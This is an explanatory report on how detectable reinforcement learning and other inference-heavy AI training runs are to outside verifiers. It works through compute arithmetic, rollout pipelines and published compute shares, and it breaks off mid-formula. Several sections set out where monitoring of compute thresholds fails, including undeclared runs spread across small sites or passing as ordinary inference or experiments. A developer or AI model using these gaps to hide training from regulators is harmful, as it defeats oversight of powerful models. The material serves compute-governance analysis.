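# How visible reinforcement learning and other inference-heavy AI training is to outside monitors

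## Why is a large pretraining run easy to notice, and what could change that?

The visibility of AI training is how well outsiders can tell that someone in a company or country is training a large AI model, and how large the effort is. It matters because several laws, and many proposed ones, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the usual reasoning, which is that ever larger training runs have made models more capable, and many of their new abilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. Regulators therefore use the size of a run to identify models that may deserve attention. Such a rule is not very useful unless someone can check compliance. For some years checking seemed manageable because each frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) was trained in one long run on one enormous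 cluster of chips, which is hard to hide. Developers now use a growing share of their computation for reinforcement learning and other inference-heavy training, which may be much harder for outsiders to see.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. It handles text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an immense body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever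 scored well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output while its weights stay fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. The amount of computation used for an answer, which researchers call test-time compute, is adjustable, since a model can reason at greater length or make several attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that raising the usual cap on how much computation AI agents may use in tests changed both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

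### How much work a pretraining run takes

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. A simple formula, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, treats as standard, gives the total for a pretraining run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a plain origin. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter ought to change costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Inference needs only the first two, so a token costs about a third as much to process as it does in training.)

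For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total that Rahman cites.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, converted operations into chips and days by assuming that an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the Llama run takes 440,000 chip-days, which is about 1,200 years on one chip or 44 days on ten thousand. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they reach 40% of their top speed, a fair assumption for a well-run cluster, the run takes ten thousand chips 110 days. Most plans for monitoring therefore assume that a large run keeps many thousands of scarce, expensive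 chips on one job for months.

The example is two years old but still about the right size. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that this count includes reinforcement learning, and worries about what it means for plans that rely on verifying compute. The worry has some basis. At 40% of top speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million H100-days. Finishing quickly still requires many chips, but run times have started to shrink, and a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish in a month.

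### Why the chips have stood together

A developer needs to put all those chips in one place because of how pretraining uses them; their number alone would not require it. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. At each step, every group uses its share to calculate how the weights should change (the gradient), and all the groups must combine their gradients before any of them can continue. This is called synchronous training, and it means every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

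One full set of changes to a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes. Sending it once would take 18 hours over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second. It takes 16 seconds over a single link of 400 gigabits per second, which Rahman describes as standard in modern data centres. A cluster has thousands of these links, each carrying only a slice of the data, so a large cluster can complete a whole cycle of computing and exchanging in about a second, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes as typical. Rahman also gives practical reasons for building a single cluster. Staff can maintain all the hardware in one location, and chips that share memory recover more easily when one of them fails, so the developer needs to save its progress less often.

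Pretraining does not have to be concentrated at one site. Newer methods let distant groups of chips work independently for many steps before combining results, though this loses some efficiency. Developers with good links between sites also have less reason to keep a run in one place. But a single cluster is still cheaper and easier for pretraining.

Inference doesn't have this constraint. A copy of the Llama model, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Servers on different continents can answer different users without communicating with each other, and each one receives and sends only text, at a few bytes per token. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference by giving groups of chips outside links with enough bandwidth for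 the tokens of inference but too little for the gradients of training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) concludes that if developers gain capability by using more inference compute when they deploy a model, they can spread that computation over many locations, and governments that track the largest data centres will learn less about who has a frontier model.

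### Site, work and total

An outsider trying to "detect training" could be looking for a large site, a certain kind of work inside a site, or the total number of operations that went into a model. Discussions often overlook this distinction, but each target requires different evidence, and attempts to detect each can fail in different ways.

A large site is easy to notice mainly because it uses so much electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, draw about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart's figure is somewhat higher per chip, at 6 megawatts for 5,000. *How to Catch a GPU* also repeats an older estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses corporate and Chinese facilities. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to check each one. Satellite images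 show the building and its cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows how much power the building consumes. Either source can reveal what the other misses. For example, a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse may still draw far too much power for one. Rahman judges that nobody can hide a data centre of frontier scale. The method fails for much smaller sites. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about a hundred H100s, and from outside their consumption looks much the same as that of the hospitals, hotels and cold stores around them.

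Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an observer can also count the chips they ship and try to trace where they went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, partly because they expect many separate data centres to become able to work as one. A fair amount of data is already public. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter, equivalent to some 2 million H100s. It also estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

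Such estimates measure a site's computing capacity, not how that capacity is used. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so most AI chips were running something other than those companies' models. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As the largest sites grow, a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of them, so an observer who finds one learns less about what is running inside it.

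To learn what the chips are doing, a verifier (the outside party doing the checking) has to read the pattern of power use or network traffic. Synchronous training makes power use rise and fall in a fairly regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues explain that inference has no steady cycle because requests join and leave the queue at every step. Satellites can't detect these patterns, so the verifier needs a meter on the supply cable or a tap on the network, which usually requires the operator's consent or a treaty that compels access.

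Most compute rules concern the total compute used in training. No instrument measures this directly, so someone has to declare it and someone else has to check. Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early and detailed attempt to describe how this could work. Each AI chip would periodically save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, complete enough for an inspector to confirm that the run produced those weights and calculate how much compute it used. Governments would keep a register of chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large stock outside the system.

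Inspectors could detect a large training run by checking a small random sample of chips. If an undeclared run occupies 10,000 chips out of a million, an inspector who reads the logs of 300 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, since the chance of missing every time is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the run occupies only 100 chips, the same effort finds it 3% of the time, so the scheme works much better against large runs. Shavit explicitly assumed that the capabilities worth regulating would continue to require large-scale training. The proposal also relied on the fact that training needs fast links between chips and inference does not.

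### The claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning challenges that premise because so much of it consists of inference. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and it has to be run a great many times to produce them. Usually one pool of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights. Developers have good reason to spend more on this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the turn to reinforcement learning. The timing is only modest evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration,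 especially since reasoning models also use more test-time compute, but it does suggest that a monitor who can see only pretraining is missing something important.

From here it is a short step to saying that inference-heavy training is invisible. That statement bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Developers can spread the work over many sites, none of them large enough to stand out.
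2. Developers can do the work in bursts, on chips that happen to be free, for example at night when fewer people use a chatbot.
3. The work resembles ordinary inference so closely that a verifier who is watching the chips cannot tell it from service to users.

If this kind of training can easily be spread across sites, searching for large sites is no longer useful, though a register of chips still is. If it can run in bursts, a developer doesn't need to set aside a block of chips for months, and a data centre being busy with paying customers no longer shows that nobody is training there. If it resembles inference, power meters and network taps can't identify it, even at a site the verifier has found and is allowed to enter. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Training that is easy to spread across sites may still leave a distinctive trace, because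 every site needs fresh copies of the weights as training goes on. Training that looks like chatbot traffic on most of the chips may still depend on a cluster somewhere that updates the model. An honest count of operations would still work if all three claims were true, provided the rule counts this kind of training, but the claims cast doubt on whether anyone could detect a dishonest count.

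## How does a reinforcement learning run use its chips?

A reinforcement learning run repeats one cycle hundreds of times. The chips usually spend most of their time in that cycle running the model, but this may account for only a quarter of the run's arithmetic because of the way a model writes text. The term "inference-heavy" may therefore describe the run's chip time but not its arithmetic.

### One update, step by step

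Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3* how their company, Prime Intellect, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token. The run used 480 H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Of these, 352 produced attempts at tasks (the generator) and 128 updated the weights (the trainer).

Each cycle starts with a batch of 256 prompts, each describing a task such as a maths problem or a bug to fix. The generator writes 16 attempts, or rollouts, for each prompt, which makes 4,096 in total. Each rollout can be up to 65,536 tokens long. A checker then scores the rollouts. For a bug fix, it runs the software's own tests and checks whether the right ones now pass.

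A score means little until the trainer knows how hard the task was. The usual solution is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage of rollout i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, in proportion to these numbers. If 12 of the 16 had been correct, a success would have earned only +0.58. (Senghaas and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division.)

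An older method, PPO, estimates the expected score with a second model, typically about as large as the first. GRPO doesn't need the second model, but it needs several rollouts per prompt so that it can compare their scores. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Chen, Cheang and Patel write in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (2026) that 8 or 16 is now usual. When all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and they contribute nothing to training, even though the generator had to write them all. In one of Chen, Cheang and Patel's test runs, on average 55% of the problems were so easy that every rollout passed.

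Finally, the trainer updates the weights and sends them to the generator. A full copy of the INTELLECT-3 model is 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The trainer has to send it once per update, about every 25 minutes in this run, whereas chips in a pretraining cluster exchange gradients about every second. Senghaas and colleagues ran each of the generator's servers independently and found that output rose in proportion to the number of servers. The 128 trainer chips still had to work in step, much like a small pretraining cluster.

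### Why one long answer holds up a batch

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must read the weights from memory, and it performs only two operations per weight, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). According to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025), an H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second and can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight is stored in one byte, an H100 writing a single answer performs only two operations in that time, which is less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

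In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process its tokens together and use each weight many times per fetch. Reading a user's prompt works the same way, which is why Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken that phase to training. Writing is limited by memory bandwidth more than by arithmetic speed, and they expect this imbalance to get worse. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

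A chip can produce more by writing many answers at once, because each fetch of the weights then serves all of them. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on one H100 and found that output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. But each answer has its own cache, a record of the text so far, which the chip must keep in memory and reread for every new token. Longer answers have larger caches, so fewer fit in memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth limits the work of rereading the caches however large the batch is.

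Batching also doesn't make any single answer finish sooner. When the Llama model with 405 billion parameters is stored at one byte per parameter on eight H100s, fetching the weights takes 15 milliseconds for each token, so an answer of 32,000 tokens takes at least eight minutes. Extra servers can generate other answers in the meantime, but they can't start on the later parts of this answer until the earlier parts are finished.

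*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in maths and programming tasks, the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. If the trainer waits for a complete batch, most of the chips generating answers will have finished long before the last answer arrives.

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements made during the development of RhymeRL, a training system that has run in production on more than a thousand chips. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 84% of the training time for a programming model and 91% for a maths model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, they took over 95%. In one step of a run on 64 chips, the first chip to finish, which waited the longest, sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. For veRL, a widely used open-source system, the paper puts the overall idle share at more than 46%. *Fast LLM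 Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of about half. It also found that doubling the chips for rollouts made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

These shares depend on the task. *RollPacker* (2025) reports a rollout share of about 70% with a smaller model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) trained a model to call software tools and found that weight updates took longer than rollouts, probably because such calls are short. The balance can also shift within a run as answers get longer. He and colleagues followed a run in which the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

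### Three ways to share out the chips

In the simplest arrangement, all the chips generate a full batch of rollouts, then switch to training on it to update the weights, and then start again. This satisfies the mathematical assumption that every rollout comes from the current model, but the whole cluster has to wait for the longest rollout to finish.

A developer can instead split the chips into two pools. One pool trains on a batch while the other generates the next, using weights that are one update old. The pools still wait for each other at the end of every batch, so a long answer still causes delays, as does a poor split of chips between the pools.

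Asynchronous training removes the wait by having the generator start a new answer as soon as one ends. Finished answers go into a queue that the trainer draws from. When new weights arrive, the generator pauses briefly to load them and then continues its unfinished answers, so one answer may come from several versions of the model. On 128 H100s, Piché and colleagues reached the same scores about twice as fast this way as with conventional training. Senghaas and colleagues found that each update took more than twice as long if they didn't load new weights mid-answer.

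Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, run several versions of the model at once so that each long answer can finish under the version that started it. They trained a model with roughly 500 billion parameters this way on 4,096 chips, and rollouts finished up to 6.2 times faster than in their synchronous system.

The arrangement also determines what there is to observe. When the same chips do both jobs, the entire cluster alternates between inference and training. In an asynchronous run, the chips that generate outputs run only inference, at a nearly constant load, with short pauses to receive new weights.

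### How old a rollout may be

The price of not waiting is staleness, the number of weight updates made since the version that produced a rollout. Developers set a limit K and require that

version being trained − version that wrote the rollout ≤ K

Piché and colleagues calculate the largest lag by dividing the time needed to generate an answer by the time per update and rounding up. If an answer takes 40 minutes and the trainer updates the model every 10 minutes, the answer's first tokens come from a version four updates old by the time it is finished. Adding trainer chips shortens the time per update and so increases the lag.

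Old rollouts are a problem because they show how an earlier version of the model behaved. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier one, but the correction becomes unreliable once the two models differ too much. Senghaas and colleagues ignore any token whose probability has more than halved or risen more than fivefold. Piché and colleagues found that conventional training worked with 32 updates per round of rollouts but broke down with 64.

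There is no agreed limit on how stale a rollout can be. *Motif 3* (2026) discards anything more than one update old. Hu and colleagues allowed 3 updates in a comparison test, Senghaas and colleagues 8, and Chen and colleagues 16. *RLAX* (2025) went up to 32. It found that raising the trainer's limit from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds without harming its main run, though very stale rollouts did slow learning in a test with a smaller model. Some systems enforce the limit only loosely. The one in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) caps unfinished work, which doesn't strictly limit the age of each rollout.

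A limit on how many updates old a rollout can be also sets a time limit. A limit of eight updates allows over three hours if each update takes 25 minutes, while a limit of 32 allows 24 minutes if each takes 45 seconds. New weights must reach the generator and finished rollouts must return within that time, so slow, large updates make it easiest to use distant generators.

### Operations, chip-hours and energy

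For a model with N parameters in use per token, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N. Let f be the number of tokens the trainer processes for each token generated. Then

generation's share of operations = 2 / (2 + 6f) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

If the trainer uses every rollout once, f is 1 and generation makes up 25% of the operations. If it uses only a quarter of them, the share is 57%. The two halves balance when it uses a third. (The formula leaves out any model that does the scoring and the extra cost of very long texts.)

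Discarding rollouts is common. In one of their runs, Chen and colleagues started more rollouts than they needed and dropped 60% of them, mostly because they were unfinished when the batch was full. If the dropped rollouts were as long as the ones they kept, generation accounted for about 45% of the operations. Some methods discard finished rollouts on purpose. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes generating a large group and training only on an informative subset. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this saves computation only in the update, because the model has already generated the unused rollouts. The run therefore uses less computation in total, and inference makes up a larger share of it.

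Chip-hours also depend on how fast the chips work. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that they reach 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining and fine-tuning but 5–20% in reinforcement learning. For a rough illustration, suppose that training runs at 20% of top speed and generation at 5%, and that a generating chip draws 70% as much power as a training one. Generation's share of the run is then:

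| Use of rollouts | Operations | Energy | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each used twice | 14% | 32% | 40% |
| Each used once | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| Half used once | 40% | 65% | 73% |
| A quarter used once | 57% | 79% | 84% |

The assumed speed for generation may well be too high. In the main run of *Trust the Critic More* (2026), each additional 10^18 operations of generation came with about 27 chip-hours, or 10 trillion operations per second per chip. That is about 1% of an H100's top speed, although those hours include scoring and weight updates. The maths model from He and colleagues also suggests that generation is slower than assumed. When chips alternate between phases, a phase's share of the time is also its share of the chip-hours, so generation took 91%. If the run trained on each rollout once, the chips performed at least 30 times as many operations per second in training as in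 generation, counting time spent waiting.

The split between generation and training also looks different when measured by the number of chips assigned to each. In the run where Chen and colleagues dropped 60% of the rollouts, 192 of 256 chips (75%) were generators, though generation accounted for 45% of operations. The INTELLECT-3 share was similar, at 73%. But Piché and colleagues, with their much smaller model, used only 48 of 128 chips to generate. A chip's assigned job also doesn't show how busy it is. When Chen and colleagues ran two equal pools of 128 chips, the trainer spent 74% of its time waiting for rollouts.

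Engineers are working to close the gap in speed. RhymeRL guesses the next several tokens from the answers the model gave to the same prompt in an earlier pass through the data. The model then checks all the guesses at once, which takes about as much memory traffic as writing a single token. Between 75% and 93% of the tokens could be reused. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times faster. Reusing tokens reduces chip-hours but not operations, since the model must still process every token it accepts, as well as the wrong guesses.

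These differences can cause large errors in a monitor's estimates. A monitor who knows only the chip-hours and assumes 40% of top speed, which a well-run pretraining cluster might reach, will overstate the operations of a generator running at 5% by a factor of eight. The developer's own records can understate the total. *Planner-R1* (2025) reconstructed its training compute from veRL's built-in meter, which covered only the weight updates and left out generation. *Trust the Critic More* counted token generation but excluded the updates. In a run that trains on a quarter of its rollouts, veRL's meter would count only 43% of the operations.

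## How much of a model's compute now lies outside pretraining?

The share depends on the unit and on how much of a project one counts. In Olmo 3, the project with the fullest public accounts, reinforcement learning made up less than 1% of the operations used to train the finished reasoning model, 8% of that model's chip-hours, and 17% of the chip-hours of the whole project. Commercial developers publish much less, but several have disclosed larger shares.

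### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power draw of the training chips more than once a second and roughly doubled the result to cover the rest of the data centre. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. The final runs behind the larger Think model used the following:

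| Stage | H100-hours | Electricity (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 6 trillion tokens | 1,050,000 | 1,423 |
| Further training on selected data and long texts | 53,000 | 67 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning | 18,000 | 25 |
| Preference training (learning to favour the better of two answers) | 700 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 27,400 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning: generator | 68,500 | 86 |

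The Instruct and Think models share the first three stages, which used 1,515 MWh. Think's own post-training used 98 MWh, or 6.5% as much, and the generator accounted for 87% of those 98 MWh. Instruct's own post-training used a seventeenth as much electricity as Think's, mainly because its answers and its reinforcement learning run were shorter. Its trainer processed 564 million tokens, compared with 18.7 billion for Think.

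Even 18.7 billion tokens is only 0.3% of what the model saw in pretraining. If the generator wrote four tokens for every one the trainer used, reinforcement learning would still have needed only about 0.7% as many operations as pretraining, yet it took 9% as many chip-hours and 7% as much electricity. If the trainer used nearly every rollout, each generator chip wrote about 76 tokens per second, using 0.5% of its peak arithmetic speed. Each generator chip still drew about 600 watts, almost as much as a chip in pretraining. The trainer's chips drew 130–220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Morrison and colleagues describe the generator as functionally identical to a large inference service.

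Development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings, took 82% of the project's 8.3 million GPU-hours. It took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and more than 91% for every later stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, explains that the theory of post-training is less developed, so the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. Counting development as well as final runs raises reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours from 8% to 17% and lowers pretraining's from 86% to 49%.

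Only some of the other half is inference-heavy. The largest part, 30% of all GPU-hours, went to further training on selected data and experiments with the data mix. That work comes after pretraining or prepares for it, but uses chips in much the same way.

These totals also leave out synthetic data, meaning training data that a model writes. The laboratory trained its models in Texas but produced this data on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee. It used 4.9 million GPU-hours there to write examples for the later training stages and to find out which reinforcement learning problems were too easy to be useful. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s, so electricity is a better basis for comparison than GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs of both model sizes. Their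 figures imply the same emissions per kilowatt-hour at both sites, which puts electricity use at about 2,030 MWh for the work on Frontier and 1,950 MWh for the final training runs.

If the generators in the experiments drew as much power as those in the final runs, rollouts used roughly 1.1 GWh in all. Adding the synthetic data brings inference to roughly a quarter of the 12.3 GWh that the project consumed.

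A frontier developer's division of compute could look quite different. The larger Olmo model's pretraining took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, around 1% of 10^26 FLOP, a rough benchmark for recent frontier models. The laboratory's reinforcement learning run was small even for a model of that size, so its share of compute probably understates the share at companies. On the other hand, a company with better-tuned systems might leave fewer trainer chips idle. The laboratory may also have used a second site because of what a non-profit could get access to. Its setup shows that a developer can separate data generation from training, but a company with large clusters of its own may have no reason to.

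### What developers have disclosed

The highest company figure comes from Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, which released its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the finished model's compute went into "additional training and RL". That would mean Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model.

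Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining, so the 85% isn't all reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't say what unit the percentage is measured in, and the Olmo accounts show how much that can matter. Moonshot trained the base model, so Cursor presumably relied on an outside figure for the other 15%. Even so, the 85% would have to be far off for the additional training to be a small share of the total. Cursor also reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, Composer 2.

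Three companies were involved in the work on Cursor's Composer 2. Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts reinforcement learning and inference for its customers. Moonshot had therefore pretrained the model, Cursor directed the later training, and Fireworks supplied the platform for at least some of it. A monitor who inspected only Cursor could have missed most of the computation.

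DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, offers the clearest comparison over time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts post-training compute at more than 10% of pretraining compute, and attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to insufficient post-training compute.

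The rise from 0.2% to over 10% may be somewhat exaggerated. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the 5,000 hours are so few that they probably exclude R1's own training. When one model learns from another, accounts of the student's compute can omit the teacher's training. In 2026, DeepSeek said it made its V4 models by training specialist models separately with reinforcement learning and then merging them by distillation, but its description doesn't give the share of compute used for that work.

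In July 2025, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). A chart at the launch suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Model providers, including xAI, often charge five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. If the chart showed chip time, and the price gap reflects how many fewer operations chips perform per second when a model writes, then reinforcement learning involved only about a fifth as many operations as pretraining.

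xAI didn't need many sites for this. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* relays that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. Work that a developer could spread out may still happen in one very visible place when the developer already has a large cluster there.

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI comes from outside estimates. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If that is right, an observer who used training compute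 to judge which model was more capable would have picked the wrong one. Neither estimate gives a ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. Anthropic's compute ceiling for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning but doesn't list it separately.

### Most research compute goes elsewhere

All these shares concern models that developers released, and final runs use only a small part of a company's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate this part at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs from the number of operations, the likely speed of the chips and the price of renting them, then matched spending to models released about three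 months later. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate of roughly $500 million out of $5 billion in 2024.

The margins of error are wide. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns. The percentages are also based on spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, Olmo's 18% falls within the same range, although Morrison and colleagues calculated it from GPU-hours.

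The other 77–90% includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never releases. Nobody has published how much of it is inference. But this mix means that a developer's research chips are typically running many different jobs, so an undeclared reinforcement learning run could pass for an experiment as well as for service to customers.

### Will the shift continue?

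In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning only because they started from almost nothing, and that its returns are too poor for it to go much further. He drew first on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. The training curve for OpenAI's next model, o3, is reasonably consistent with this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

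Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates had equated such a step with about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so matching one step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

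Poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it used little compute. If it added 1% to pretraining compute for o1, a tenfold increase for o3 still added only 10%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that its main competitors were close.

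On this view, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer answers. In one early comparison, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model, and the extra length raised its score more than better use of each token did. The developer then pays for those longer answers every time someone uses the model.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little information a rollout carries. A pass-or-fail task yields at most one bit, and yields a full bit only when the model has a 50% chance of success. If one attempt takes more than a million tokens, the model learns less than one bit per million tokens generated. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Ord puts the difference in information per operation at around a factor of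 a million.

That factor can't by itself explain the shallow slope, because a constant handicap would shift the whole curve without flattening it. The growing length of answers might explain it. During DeepSeek-R1's training, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope. Developers could recover some of the loss by limiting answer length or supplying better tasks.

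In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it do so often takes less compute than training it further. But it notes that the data on scaling are thin, and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that such training lets models do things they couldn't have done with any amount of extra thinking. This last point seems to me the most damaging to the forecast, because the AIME graphs track a single test that the models could already partly solve. The factor of a million is also uncertain, since it comes from multiplying one rough conversion by another.

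Developers were still planning to spend more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and tasks used to train models.

Studies from 2026 have begun to test how a developer should divide a fixed budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because it made many complete runs affordable. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results fitted a simple rule:

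score = level set by pretraining + slope × log10(reinforcement learning compute / reference amount)

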